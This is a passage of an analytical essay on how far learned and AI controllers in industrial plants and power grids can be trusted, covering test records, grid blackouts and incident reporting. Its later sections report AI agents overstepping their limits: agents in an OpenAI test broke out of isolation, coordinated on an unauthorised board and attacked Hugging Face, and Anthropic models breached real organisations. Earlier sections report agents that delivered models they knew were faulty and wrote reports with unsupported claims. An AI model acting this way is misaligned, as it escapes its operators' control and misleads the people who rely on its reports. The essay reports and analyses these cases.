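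These cases are good evidence that learned controllers can work outside the laboratory for months. But nearly all the figures come from companies that built, bought or sell the systems, and a company whose trial failed has little reason to publish the results. Energy savings are also a poor measure of reliability. It would be more useful to know how often the software gave up control or an operator took it back, and what the plant was doing at the time.

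The successes also have conditions in common. Cooling systems and distillation columns respond over minutes rather than milliseconds, and they have many sensors. Their owners limited the software's authority and kept a conventional way to run the equipment. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for using a learned controller under similar conditions than without them.

### The timber kiln

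In November 2026 the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen reported a much less encouraging test at the research institute RISE. AI agents had to monitor a drying kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

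Elektroniktidningen names neither the models nor the number of runs. The number matters because no successes in three runs would be compatible with agents that find the fault 60 percent of the time, while no successes in 100 runs would rule out any rate above about 3 percent. The test is an early result from a broader project, which runs from April 2026 to April 2029 with 11.8 million kronor of public money, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*. The project aims to connect industrial control systems securely to modern digital infrastructure, not to rank AI models.

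A control loop can hide a drifting sensor or a slowly blocking cooling jacket. Suppose a timber kiln should stay at 60 percent humidity, but its sensor drifts upward by 0.2 points a day. Each day the controller dries the air a little more to bring the reading back to 60. After 50 days the sensor still reads 60, but the real humidity is 50 percent, and the timber may dry too fast and crack. To find the fault, an agent needs other evidence, such as a second sensor, the position of the vents or the moisture in the wood.

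Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, says that an agent's tools limit both how well it can perform and how much harm it can do, because they determine what it can see and do. If the kiln agents had no other evidence, no supervisor could have found the fault, so we can learn little about the models from their failure. If they had the evidence and didn't use it, a better sensor would not have helped. RISE is now working on giving agents descriptions of what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees, for instance, is normal in a kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system.

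Some evidence suggests that agents overlook information they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs by groups of language-model agents. Most of the errors came early, and in most runs the record already contained evidence that should have stopped the work. Agents detected a problem in a third of the runs but never removed its effects. The runs show how agents fail, but they did not involve industrial plants, and because all of them were failures, they cannot show how often agents fail.

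Other tests went better. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) gave each module of a factory its own agent. The agents diagnosed faults without preprogrammed rules for handling failures. The type of fault may partly explain the difference from the kiln. A machine that fails to finish a step gives an agent something definite to investigate. But *From Detection to Action* (2026) points out that faults in chemical and similar processes often cause subtle symptoms that depend on what the plant is doing.

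*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports live runs on industrial equipment in which language-model agents had to bring quantities such as the dew point of the returning air into a target band. They succeeded in 12 of 14 runs. A safety layer checked every setpoint change and refused nine that would have exceeded a limit on total change and one that was too large a step. The agents' reports were less reliable than their control, and an owner who relied on them would have got a poor picture of some runs. With the model GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68 percent of the factual claims in a run lacked support in the evidence the agent had just seen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4 to 19 percent.

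The software around a model can also change the result. *OperAItor* (2026) tests agents on a simulated acetone plant with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. The plant stopped in 18 fault scenarios without an agent, and in 13 with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. It stopped in 7 when fixed rules checked the model's proposed actions, but in 15 when a language model checked them. Larger models might not show the same pattern.

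An AI model's harness is the software that chooses what information the model receives and carries out its commands. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper, treats the harness rather than the model as the real controller, because the harness affects how quickly relevant information drops out of the model's view and how many steps pass between detecting a problem and correcting it. If the paper is right, a test result applies to the model and harness together, and a supplier that changes the harness should repeat the test even if the model stays the same.

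These results are consistent with the successes in Yokkaichi and at Google. Those controllers each learned one process from its own data or simulator, while the kiln agents were language models that had to work out what was wrong. A plant could reasonably trust a specialised controller to set a valve without trusting a general-purpose agent to notice that the controller's sensor had drifted.

### From the simulator to the machine

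Most learned controllers for heavy equipment are trained in simulators because trial and error on the real machine would be too expensive. Umeå University gives this reason for its work on forestry machines, and says that collecting the training data on real ones would also be dangerous. It says this was the first time AI had controlled such a complex machine.

Viktor Wiberg and colleagues describe one such transfer in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Active Suspension Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a forestry vehicle whose hydraulic suspension responded slowly. They adjusted the simulator to match measurements of the real vehicle, added delays to the simulated commands, and penalised abrupt changes of command during training. The resulting controllers drove the real vehicle almost as well as the simulated one. Controllers trained without the penalty switched rapidly between extremes.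 These looked smooth and scored highly in the simulator but worked poorly on the vehicle, so the simulator's score alone would not have distinguished them from the good controllers.

A common precaution is domain randomisation, or varying the simulator's properties during training. For the example reactor, engineers could make the coolant 20 percent weaker in one practice run and 20 percent stronger in the next. A controller that copes with the whole range should cope with the real reactor if the reactor's properties fall within that range. But randomisation doesn't help with anything the simulator leaves out. If the simulator doesn't include deposits in the cooling jacket, varying the feed won't teach the controller to handle them.

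In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a learned controller to shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. They knew their simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they trained the controller to avoid them. It then worked on the real machine without further training. This is a strong result for a fast and difficult process, but each experiment lasted only a few seconds, too short to show how the controller would handle slow changes such as wear.

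In Elektroniktidningen's *Algoryx vill bygga grundmodeller för den fysiska världen*, Kenneth Bodin, head of the Swedish simulation company Algoryx, says that rough simulations and video are enough for a general model of physical behaviour. He says that tuning the model for a particular machine takes data from that machine or a very accurate simulation of it. He also says that very few machines on the market are genuinely AI-controlled. Algoryx sells accurate simulation, so he has an interest in the claim about tuning. His claim about the market is harder to dismiss, because it is inconvenient for a company that hopes to supply such machines.

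AI agents have also begun to build the simulators. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) examines 48 models of artificial test systems that had the required form but failed to reproduce the system's behaviour. Forty-two did not match the data they were fitted to, and the other six matched that data but failed on a new experiment. Some agents overlooked or misjudged the mismatch, and at least as many noticed it and delivered the model anyway. A simple comparison with the original data would have caught most of the bad models, but someone other than the agent has to make it.

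### How much a clean record can prove

Even a perfect test record leaves room for a dangerous failure rate. If a controller fails at random r times an hour on average, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). This chance drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So after n hours with no failures, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence only that

r < 3/n.

The 35-day trial in Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours. If it had no failures, it showed that failures came less often than once in 280 hours, or about 12 days. The X-15's adaptive system had flown 64 times before the flight that killed Adams. Even if all 64 flights had been flawless, they would have shown only that the risk was below about 5 percent per flight.

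Suppose the example plant's owner wants to show that the controller causes fewer than one dangerous upset in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. The controller would have to run for 300,000 hours without an upset, which is 34 years on one plant. A single upset during the test would extend it to about 54 years. The target is modest, because the plant would still rely on the alarm and the shutdown to stop most upsets from becoming accidents. Confirming an accident rate of one in 10,000 years the same way would take 30,000 years.

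Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about aircraft software in 1993. The usual target for such software was one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which no practical amount of testing could confirm. Engineers who need failure rates this low must therefore combine tests with other evidence, such as knowledge of the design and separate measurements of each safeguard, as in the calculation for layers of protection.

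A simulator can supply the hours quickly. A thousand copies, each running a hundred times faster than the real plant, would complete 300,000 hours in three hours. But the result holds only for conditions that the simulator includes. Suppose the real reactor spends 1 percent of its time in conditions that nobody simulated, and the controller fails once every 100 hours in those conditions. They alone would cause 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 failures an hour, which is one every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months, however many hours the simulator had run without a failure.

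The formula also treats every hour as equally informative, but engineers can learn more per hour by searching for conditions that make the controller fail. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, who searched for disturbances that would cause a learned controller to fail, rather than choosing disturbances at random. The search found failures that random testing would almost never have produced, and the researchers could then use them in training. For the example plant, a day of tests with old catalyst, a slow feed and a drifting sensor might reveal more than a year of uneventful operation. Such a search can prove that a controller is unsafe, but if it finds nothing, it gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how often the worst conditions will occur or whether the search missed some.

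The 34-year estimate is also valid only if nothing important changes. The plant would replace its catalyst many times in that period, and the supplier would probably update the software every year. If an update changes the controller's behaviour, the earlier hours may no longer count. Pooling data is quicker, since 34 plants could collect 300,000 hours in about a year, but they would all have to run the same version under conditions similar to the owner's. A year of data would still not show what happens to equipment in its tenth year, and all 34 plants would share any flaw that appeared only then.

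## Whether connected systems fail in ways nobody listed

Testing one controller by itself, even for a long time, leaves out most of what happens when it is connected to other people's equipment. Perrow's theory implies that the worst accidents in connected systems come from combinations of failures that no prior analysis included. This can be checked against past failures, because official investigators often try to establish what people knew beforehand.

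An investigation may find that nobody had thought of the hazard. It may instead find that somebody had described the hazard, but the people who could have removed it did nothing or acted too late. Or it may find that different people knew about each part, but nobody had put the parts together. Only the first of these three findings would make the failure unforeseeable.

### The North American blackout of 2003

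On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. In its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a joint US and Canadian task force traced the failure to the area around Cleveland, Ohio, where the local utility was FirstEnergy.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down, so more power has to come in over long lines |
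| 14:14 | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails without any warning |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line at 44% of its rated load touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree, at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third does the same, at 93% |
| 16:06 | An overloaded fourth line disconnects, and the failure starts to spread |
| 16:13 | More than 500 generating units have stopped |

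Each line that disconnected pushed its load onto the others, which made them heat up and sag. FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms, so they didn't know they were losing lines, and they doubted the neighbouring companies that phoned to ask. The regional coordinator should have noticed, but its own monitoring tool wasn't working for most of the afternoon because an analyst had switched off its automatic trigger to correct a data problem and forgotten to switch it on again. Investigators estimated that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected might have prevented the wider blackout, which eventually cut off about 61,800 megawatts.

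Nobody knew about the software fault, which appeared only when two parts of the program changed the same data at almost the same instant. Engineers at General Electric, which had supplied the program, needed weeks of testing to find it. A GE manager told the news site SecurityFocus that the software had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing. By the rule for clean records, this shows only that failures come less often than once in a million hours. A hundred control rooms together run for 876,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with nearly one such failure a year among them.

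The other hazards were already familiar. Trees had helped cause two large blackouts in the western United States in 1996, and the task force found that poor training and operators' inability to see the wider system had also contributed to earlier failures. It concluded that the 2003 blackout was preventable. Probably no analyst had listed this exact combination of overgrown trees, an alarm that didn't sound and a forgotten switch. But nobody needed to, because trimming the trees would have stopped the sequence at its third step, whatever was wrong in the control room.

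### The flash crash of 2010

US share prices fell by several percent within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss soon after. The two US market regulators published their explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 14:32 a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then sold them on, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of similar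 size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

The arithmetic resembles that of coupled control loops. Let V be the ordinary volume per minute, s the program's sales per minute, and m the number of trades that each contract leads to, counting the program's own sale. Then

s = 0.09 × (V + m·s), so s = 0.09·V / (1 − 0.09·m).

If V is 10,000 and nobody resells, m is 1 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. With m at 5 it sells about 1,640, and with m at 10 it sells 9,000. When m is above about 11 there is no steady rate, and sales keep accelerating until something stops them. On the day, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped them by pausing trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. The exchange did not need to foresee the cause for this to work, which is good evidence for safeguards that respond to a symptom.

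People had known about the separate causes of the 2010 flash crash for years. After the crash of October 1987, a presidential task force described how institutions following computerised rules had sold futures into a falling market. Exchanges then introduced market-wide trading halts, but prices in 2010 did not fall far enough to trigger them. The designers of the selling program knew that it tied its sales to trading volume, and the high-frequency firms knew how quickly they passed contracts on. Nothing in the regulators' account suggests that anyone had worked out how the two would interact.

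In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The regulators' report doesn't mention his scheme, although they had the trading records and almost five months to study them, so even a list that experts compile after a failure can be incomplete.

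### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost all their mainland power on 28 April 2025. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that the collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

Power and voltage on the Iberian grid had begun to swing about half an hour earlier. Operators calmed the swings with standard measures, reducing exports to France and connecting more lines. These measures also raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded line pushes voltage up. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran in a mode that didn't adjust to voltage. As the voltage rose, some generators disconnected to protect themselves. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected.

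In March 2026, the European association of grid operators published its expert panel's final report on the 2025 Iberian blackout (ENTSO-E, 2026). The 49-member panel attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and generators disconnecting. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel treated the failure to control excess voltage as a key factor but not the only cause. Digital Substation goes further and calls the blackout a systemic failure of voltage management.

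In 2025, ENTSO-E described the blackout as the first in Europe in which excess voltage disconnected one plant after another. Earlier blackouts had mostly involved overloaded lines or too little generation. But excess voltage was a known risk. The Spanish grid operator had proposed years earlier that renewable plants should help control voltage, and the regulator approved the change only in June 2025, after the blackout. The Spanish government's investigation found that the grid had fewer conventional plants assigned to voltage control that day than on any other day that year, and that some generators disconnected before the voltage reached the limit at which the rules allowed them to.

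Specialists had therefore warned about the weak voltage control, and operators knew that their remedy for the swings raised the voltage. But it seems nobody had studied the two problems together on a day with so few plants available to absorb the rise.

### Virginia's data centres

Data centres are now large enough to cause this kind of trouble, and northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand there, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, left the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the US and Canadian grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

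At about 7 p.m. a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line and caused a short circuit. Most such faults clear by themselves, so the line's protection equipment was set to reconnect it automatically, three times from each end. The equipment worked as designed, but because this fault was permanent, the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut nearby voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

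Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage dips. After a single dip, many sites return to the grid within moments. Some also have a control that counts dips and typically moves the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours.

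Both rules are reasonable, because retrying restores most lines quickly and counting dips protects computers from a grid that keeps failing. But the utility's engineers chose the first rule and the data centres' engineers the second, and the retries happened to come fast enough to set off the counters. If each round of retries had come more than a minute after the last, there would not have been three dips within a minute.

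Losing demand is dangerous because generators keep producing power that nobody is using, which raises frequency and voltage. In 2024 the effect was mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and returned to normal in about four minutes. Meanwhile, operators switched off equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC was concerned that planners had always prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not of so much demand.

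In this case, AI's infrastructure disturbed a control system, but fixed protection rules disconnected the load, not an AI. NERC doesn't say how much of the load was AI computing. AI matters here because it makes such loads grow, and a cluster of small sites with the same settings would hardly have affected the grid.

### The repeat in 2026

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, recorded a similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025, 40 days after NERC had published its review. The largest such loss came on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took out one line at 7:56 in the morning, and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load moved to backup power. Voltage then rose so much that another 1,099 megawatts switched to backup too. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two shifts, and doesn't explain the difference.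 Demand across its region fell by nearly 4 percent, and operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

PJM describes a single fault in 2026 and attributes the second wave to high voltage that the first wave had caused. The 2024 failure involved a series of retries, so slower retries would have helped then, but they would probably have done nothing in 2026. An article in POWER calls the 2026 failure a repeat of 2024 on a larger scale, which is right about the general hazard but not about the sequence.

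The second wave is the more worrying part. It was 37 percent as large as the first. If every wave set off another one r times its own size, the total would be

total = first wave / (1 − r).

With r at 0.37, a first wave of 2,970 megawatts would grow to about 4,700. With r at 0.9 it would reach 29,700, and with r at 1 or more the disconnections would continue until no sensitive equipment remained connected. The real disconnections stopped after the second wave. In Spain, r was in effect above 1 for about a minute and a half, although generators disconnected there rather than data centres. No one has published an estimate of r for Virginia, and it would change as companies build more data centres near each other.

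The hazard was already known by July 2026. PJM points out that wind and solar plants once had the same problem, with electronics set to disconnect during minor disturbances, and that it had agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. NERC also noted that cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites had dropped off other grids in similar incidents. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that NERC had analysed numerous such losses since 2022 and that planning studies had predicted none of them. The studies failed because they represented data centres as ordinary demand, so even thousands of simulated faults could miss a disconnection.

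### What the grid's regulators have required

NERC issued recommendations about large loads in September 2025 and learned from the replies that most grid companies lacked adequate methods for data centres. In May 2026 it went further and issued an alert listing seven "Essential Actions". Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) says this was the third alert at this level in NERC's history.

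The actions in NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) are mostly ways for grid companies to find out how data centres' equipment will behave. Grid planners should collect each data centre's protection settings, including when it disconnects and how it reconnects, and simulate faults that could make many sites disconnect at the same time. Where possible, grid companies should test a new site at 10 percent above and below normal voltage with its computers running. They should also study a site again if its use changes, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Companies had to report their progress by August, but NERC could not penalise those that took none of the actions.

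Binding rules are coming more slowly. FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC on 16 July to file enforceable standards by the end of the year, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). The record loss in Virginia came six days later. Even then, PJM said that the first standards would not specify which voltage dips data centres must stay connected through, and that it expected those requirements in 2027. Some grid operators are moving sooner. Texas is introducing mandatory rules of this kind, according to *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026), and PJM filed its own in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

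The standards may also miss smaller sites. In May, NERC was planning to register data centres of 20 megawatts or more. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives a threshold of 50 megawatts for the standards as they stood in October. Forty sites of 40 megawatts each would fall below that threshold. If they shared settings, they could remove 1,600 megawatts of demand at once, more than in 2024.

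### Which hazards people had known about

| Case | What people knew beforehand | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | Trees, poor training and poor visibility had caused earlier blackouts; nobody knew of the software fault | Mostly a neglected warning |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Mechanical selling had worsened the 1987 crash; each firm knew its own program | Parts known, combination not |
| Iberia, 2025 | The grid operator had asked for better voltage control; operators knew the side effect of their remedy | Both |
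| Virginia, 2024 | Each side knew its own settings; other large loads had already dropped off other grids | Parts known, combination mostly not |
| Virginia, 2026 | NERC had published the hazard 18 months earlier | Neglected, or at least too slow a response |

None of the five cases clearly involved a hazard nobody had thought of. The software fault in Ohio comes closest, but it was obvious that alarms could fail, and a second program that checked whether the alarm software was still running would have caught the fault. These cases are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that the important failures are unforeseeable. They fit Perrow's narrower point about interactions much better, since in three of them equipment or programs working as designed caused much of the damage.

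Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. If experts publish 500 warnings and only five come true, all five failures will look foreseeable afterwards, but a manager with money for 20 repairs would still have had to guess beforehand which warnings mattered. Five famous cases also can't show how common each finding is, though they do show that a lack of imagination was not the main problem in those five.

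In Virginia and Spain, many separately owned devices responded to the same signal in the same way at about the same time, and combinations of this kind are easier to search for. An owner with 50 devices can ask of each one what would happen if every similar device in the area did the same thing at the same moment. That takes 50 questions, while checking every group of three devices would mean examining 19,600 groups. If the example reactor's controller cuts its steam use whenever pressure in the shared pipes dips, and the neighbouring units have bought the same controller, one dip could make all of them cut back together and send the pressure up. The question would not have found the combination in Ohio, where the failures had nothing in common.

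### Interacting AI agents

Automated traders and data-centre controls follow fixed rules that their owners could, in principle, have shown each other. Agents built on language models may work out their behaviour as they go, which would make it harder for owners to share that information in advance. Zhang distinguishes older factory agents, which could only choose among moves that a designer had listed, from newer ones, which can propose new kinds of request or arrangement. Engineers made the older agents safe mainly by limiting the messages they could send each other, and Zhang argues that this won't work for the newer ones. He calls the typical failure of newer agents "emergent coordination instability", but he reports no experiment in which it happened, so it is a prediction based on how such agents work. The flash crash also suggests that he overestimates how well fixed rules prevent instability,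 because programs with narrow rules became unstable together.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes four ways a power grid could go wrong if AI agents traded and managed its electricity. Trading agents might copy each other and make prices swing, keep prices high without any agreement, produce chaotic prices because they follow different strategies, or develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. The paper presents these as scenarios and gives no measured frequency for any of them in a working grid. Other research supports some of them. For example, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs in a simulated market could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

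| Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Factory agents will become unstable when they coordinate | Argument, no measurement |
| AI agents in a power grid will herd, collude or behave chaotically | Scenario |
| Learning programs can keep prices high without an agreement | Measurement in a simulated market |
| Automated traders can speed up each other's selling | Measurement in a real market |
| Many data centres can leave the grid at once | Measurement on a real grid |

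The measured cases all involve fixed rules or simple learning programs, so we don't yet know how language-model agents would behave in the same position. We may find out soon, because energy traders increasingly use AI, according to Baker Botts, a law firm that advises energy companies (*For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance*, 2026). In guidance published in November, FERC tells traders to test and audit AI trading strategies and holds them responsible for manipulation by their software. But this guidance addresses each firm's conduct separately. The selling program of 2010 was not manipulative and might have passed such a test, since past prices would not have shown how other traders' programs would react to it.

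AI agents have already acted on outside systems without permission. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

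These incidents happened in computer networks rather than plants, and no agent moved a valve or opened a breaker. But unplanned communication between agents, one of the four grid scenarios, has now happened outside a grid. The agents at OpenAI were dangerous because they coordinated well, which is nearly the opposite of the instability Zhang expects. A plant owner who uses one agent to run a process and another to check it is relying on the two to fail separately, but the agents at OpenAI were supposed to be separated and in practice were not.

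Deliberate interference is also harder to forecast. Laboratory work in 2026 suggests that AI reduces the expertise people need to interfere with industrial equipment, so any forecast that relied on that expertise staying scarce is now less reliable.

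## How to decide when the forecast cannot be trusted

The owner of the example plant has to decide what to do about the learned controller, and not installing it is also a decision. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Methods for choosing such actions range from those that need a rough forecast to those that need hardly any forecast.

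### One choice and three futures

Suppose the owner can give the controller full authority now, extend its authority in stages, or wait. In the staged option, the controller first advises the operators, then adjusts setpoints within narrow limits, and gets wider limits only after passing tests. The table gives invented ten-year payoffs in millions of dollars.

| Choice | AI is reliable | AI has rare serious faults | Progress stalls |
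|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI control | 100 | −80 | −20 |
| Staged authority | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting helps a little in the last two futures because the owner learns from other plants' mistakes and avoids buying a system that nobody will support.

The usual rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. If the three futures have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, full control is worth 80 − 8 − 2 = 70, staging 51.5 and waiting 2. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, staging is worth 40, full control 22 and waiting 5. The rule assumes that the probabilities are well founded and that the owner could survive losing 80 million. A large company with fifty plants can treat that loss as one bad result among many, but a company with one plant might go bankrupt.

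The same arithmetic shows how accurate the forecast has to be. If the chance of a stall stays at 10 percent and q is the chance of rare serious faults, full control beats staging when

88 − 180q > 54.5 − 30q,

which means when q is below about 22 percent. Two engineers who put q at 2 and 15 percent disagree a lot about the technology but not about what to do. The threshold moves with the payoffs. If serious faults led to a loss of 180 instead of 80, it would drop to about 13 percent, and the two engineers would have something to argue about.

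### Reference classes

One way to estimate q is to count how often similar projects went wrong. This is called reference class forecasting, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, developed it from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster picks a group of finished projects, collects their results, and places the new project within the range of those results. Only a specific reason, not general confidence in the team, justifies moving the estimate away from the middle.

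Suppose a supplier promises to have the controller running in six months. Of 20 earlier installations, ten took more than nine months and four took more than fourteen. Based on that record, the project has a 50 percent chance of finishing within nine months, and an owner who wants an 80 percent chance of finishing on time should allow fourteen.

Process plants have records of this kind. Merrow, Phillips and Myers studied 44 plants for RAND in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981) and found that projects using more unproven technology tended to have larger cost overruns and to fall further short of their planned output. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) later compared forecasting methods on data from real projects and found that forecasts based on reference classes were more accurate than the usual methods for both cost and duration.

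The difficulty is choosing the reference class. Conventional control upgrades have a long record, but none of them involved a controller that learned. Learned controllers in chemical plants are few, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that sell them. Suppose 2 of 200 conventional upgrades had led to a serious fault, and 1 of 4 learned controllers had. The owner would estimate q at 1 percent using the first class and 25 percent using the second, and the threshold lies between the two. Even a sensible class can give too low an estimate. Before Edinburgh built its tram line, consultants using this method estimated an 80 percent chance that it would cost no more than £400 million, while the promoters' estimate was £320 million. The city paid £776 million for a shorter line than planned.

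### Counting near misses

Serious accidents are too rare to give the owner a usable rate, so it makes sense to count near misses. Suppose 100 plants run similar controllers for 8,000 hours a year each, and in a year they report a total of 40 cases in which an independent safeguard blocked a dangerous command from the controller. That is one near miss every 20,000 hours. If the safeguard fails one time in 100, the plants should expect one accident every 2 million hours, or one every 250 years at each plant, which is too rare for a single plant to estimate from its own accidents.

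In the United States, government agencies have begun to define what such reports should cover. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. The document defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or human oversight. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

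National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists examples of control incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA, including an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorisation. An agent that opened a coolant valve outside its task could therefore count as one. But the agencies' ten incident practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask these organisations to meet any legal reporting duties first, then share control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

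The definition is also narrower than a plant needs. It leaves out actions caused by an attacker, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. It would probably also leave out a learned controller that overcools the reactor because its score rewards low steam use, since the controller is doing what it was trained to do. The owner cares about all of these cases, so the plant should keep its own log of every command that an independent safeguard blocked and sort out the causes later.

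Incident rates from AI testing are hard to interpret without a record of the test conditions. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, published in Eurasia Review, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July, or about 8 percent. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24 reports that one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 0.004 percent. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second. The British testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to find the limits of what the agents could do, so both figures can be correct without being much use for predicting how an agent will behave in a control room.

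Even the number of incidents depends on who counts. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that four laboratories disclosed about 30 cases between July and October, while his own tally is over 80. He has a commercial interest in a high count, but the delays he lists are a good reason to think that counts of recent months miss cases that come to light later. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May.

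A usable base rate requires the hours of operation as well as the incidents, along with the controller's version, the limits on its authority and the conditions at the time. Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record of what the agent's task was, which boundary it crossed, how people found out and what they changed before restarting. It adds that an agent's own explanation cannot replace independent logs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May also asked for common reporting formats and warned that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may respond differently the second time.

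NASA has collected voluntary reports from aviation since 1976, and it warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. A plant where operators trust their managers may report ten times as many near misses as a more dangerous plant where they don't. Automatic logs from the safeguards would avoid much of this problem. Near misses also predict only accidents with the same mechanism, so a thousand blocked valve commands would not reveal the danger from unreacted feed if no safeguard measured it.

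### Expert panels and conditional questions

Where there are few records, the owner can ask people who know the field. The best-known procedure for this is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Panel members answer separately and give their reasons. An organiser circulates an anonymous summary, and the members revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity keeps members from deferring to the most senior person. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on the method in 1999 and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and the same in two.

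Adding more experts helps less than people expect, because experts read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If each expert's error has a typical size of 1 and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of an average over n experts has a typical size of

√(0.5 + 0.5/n).

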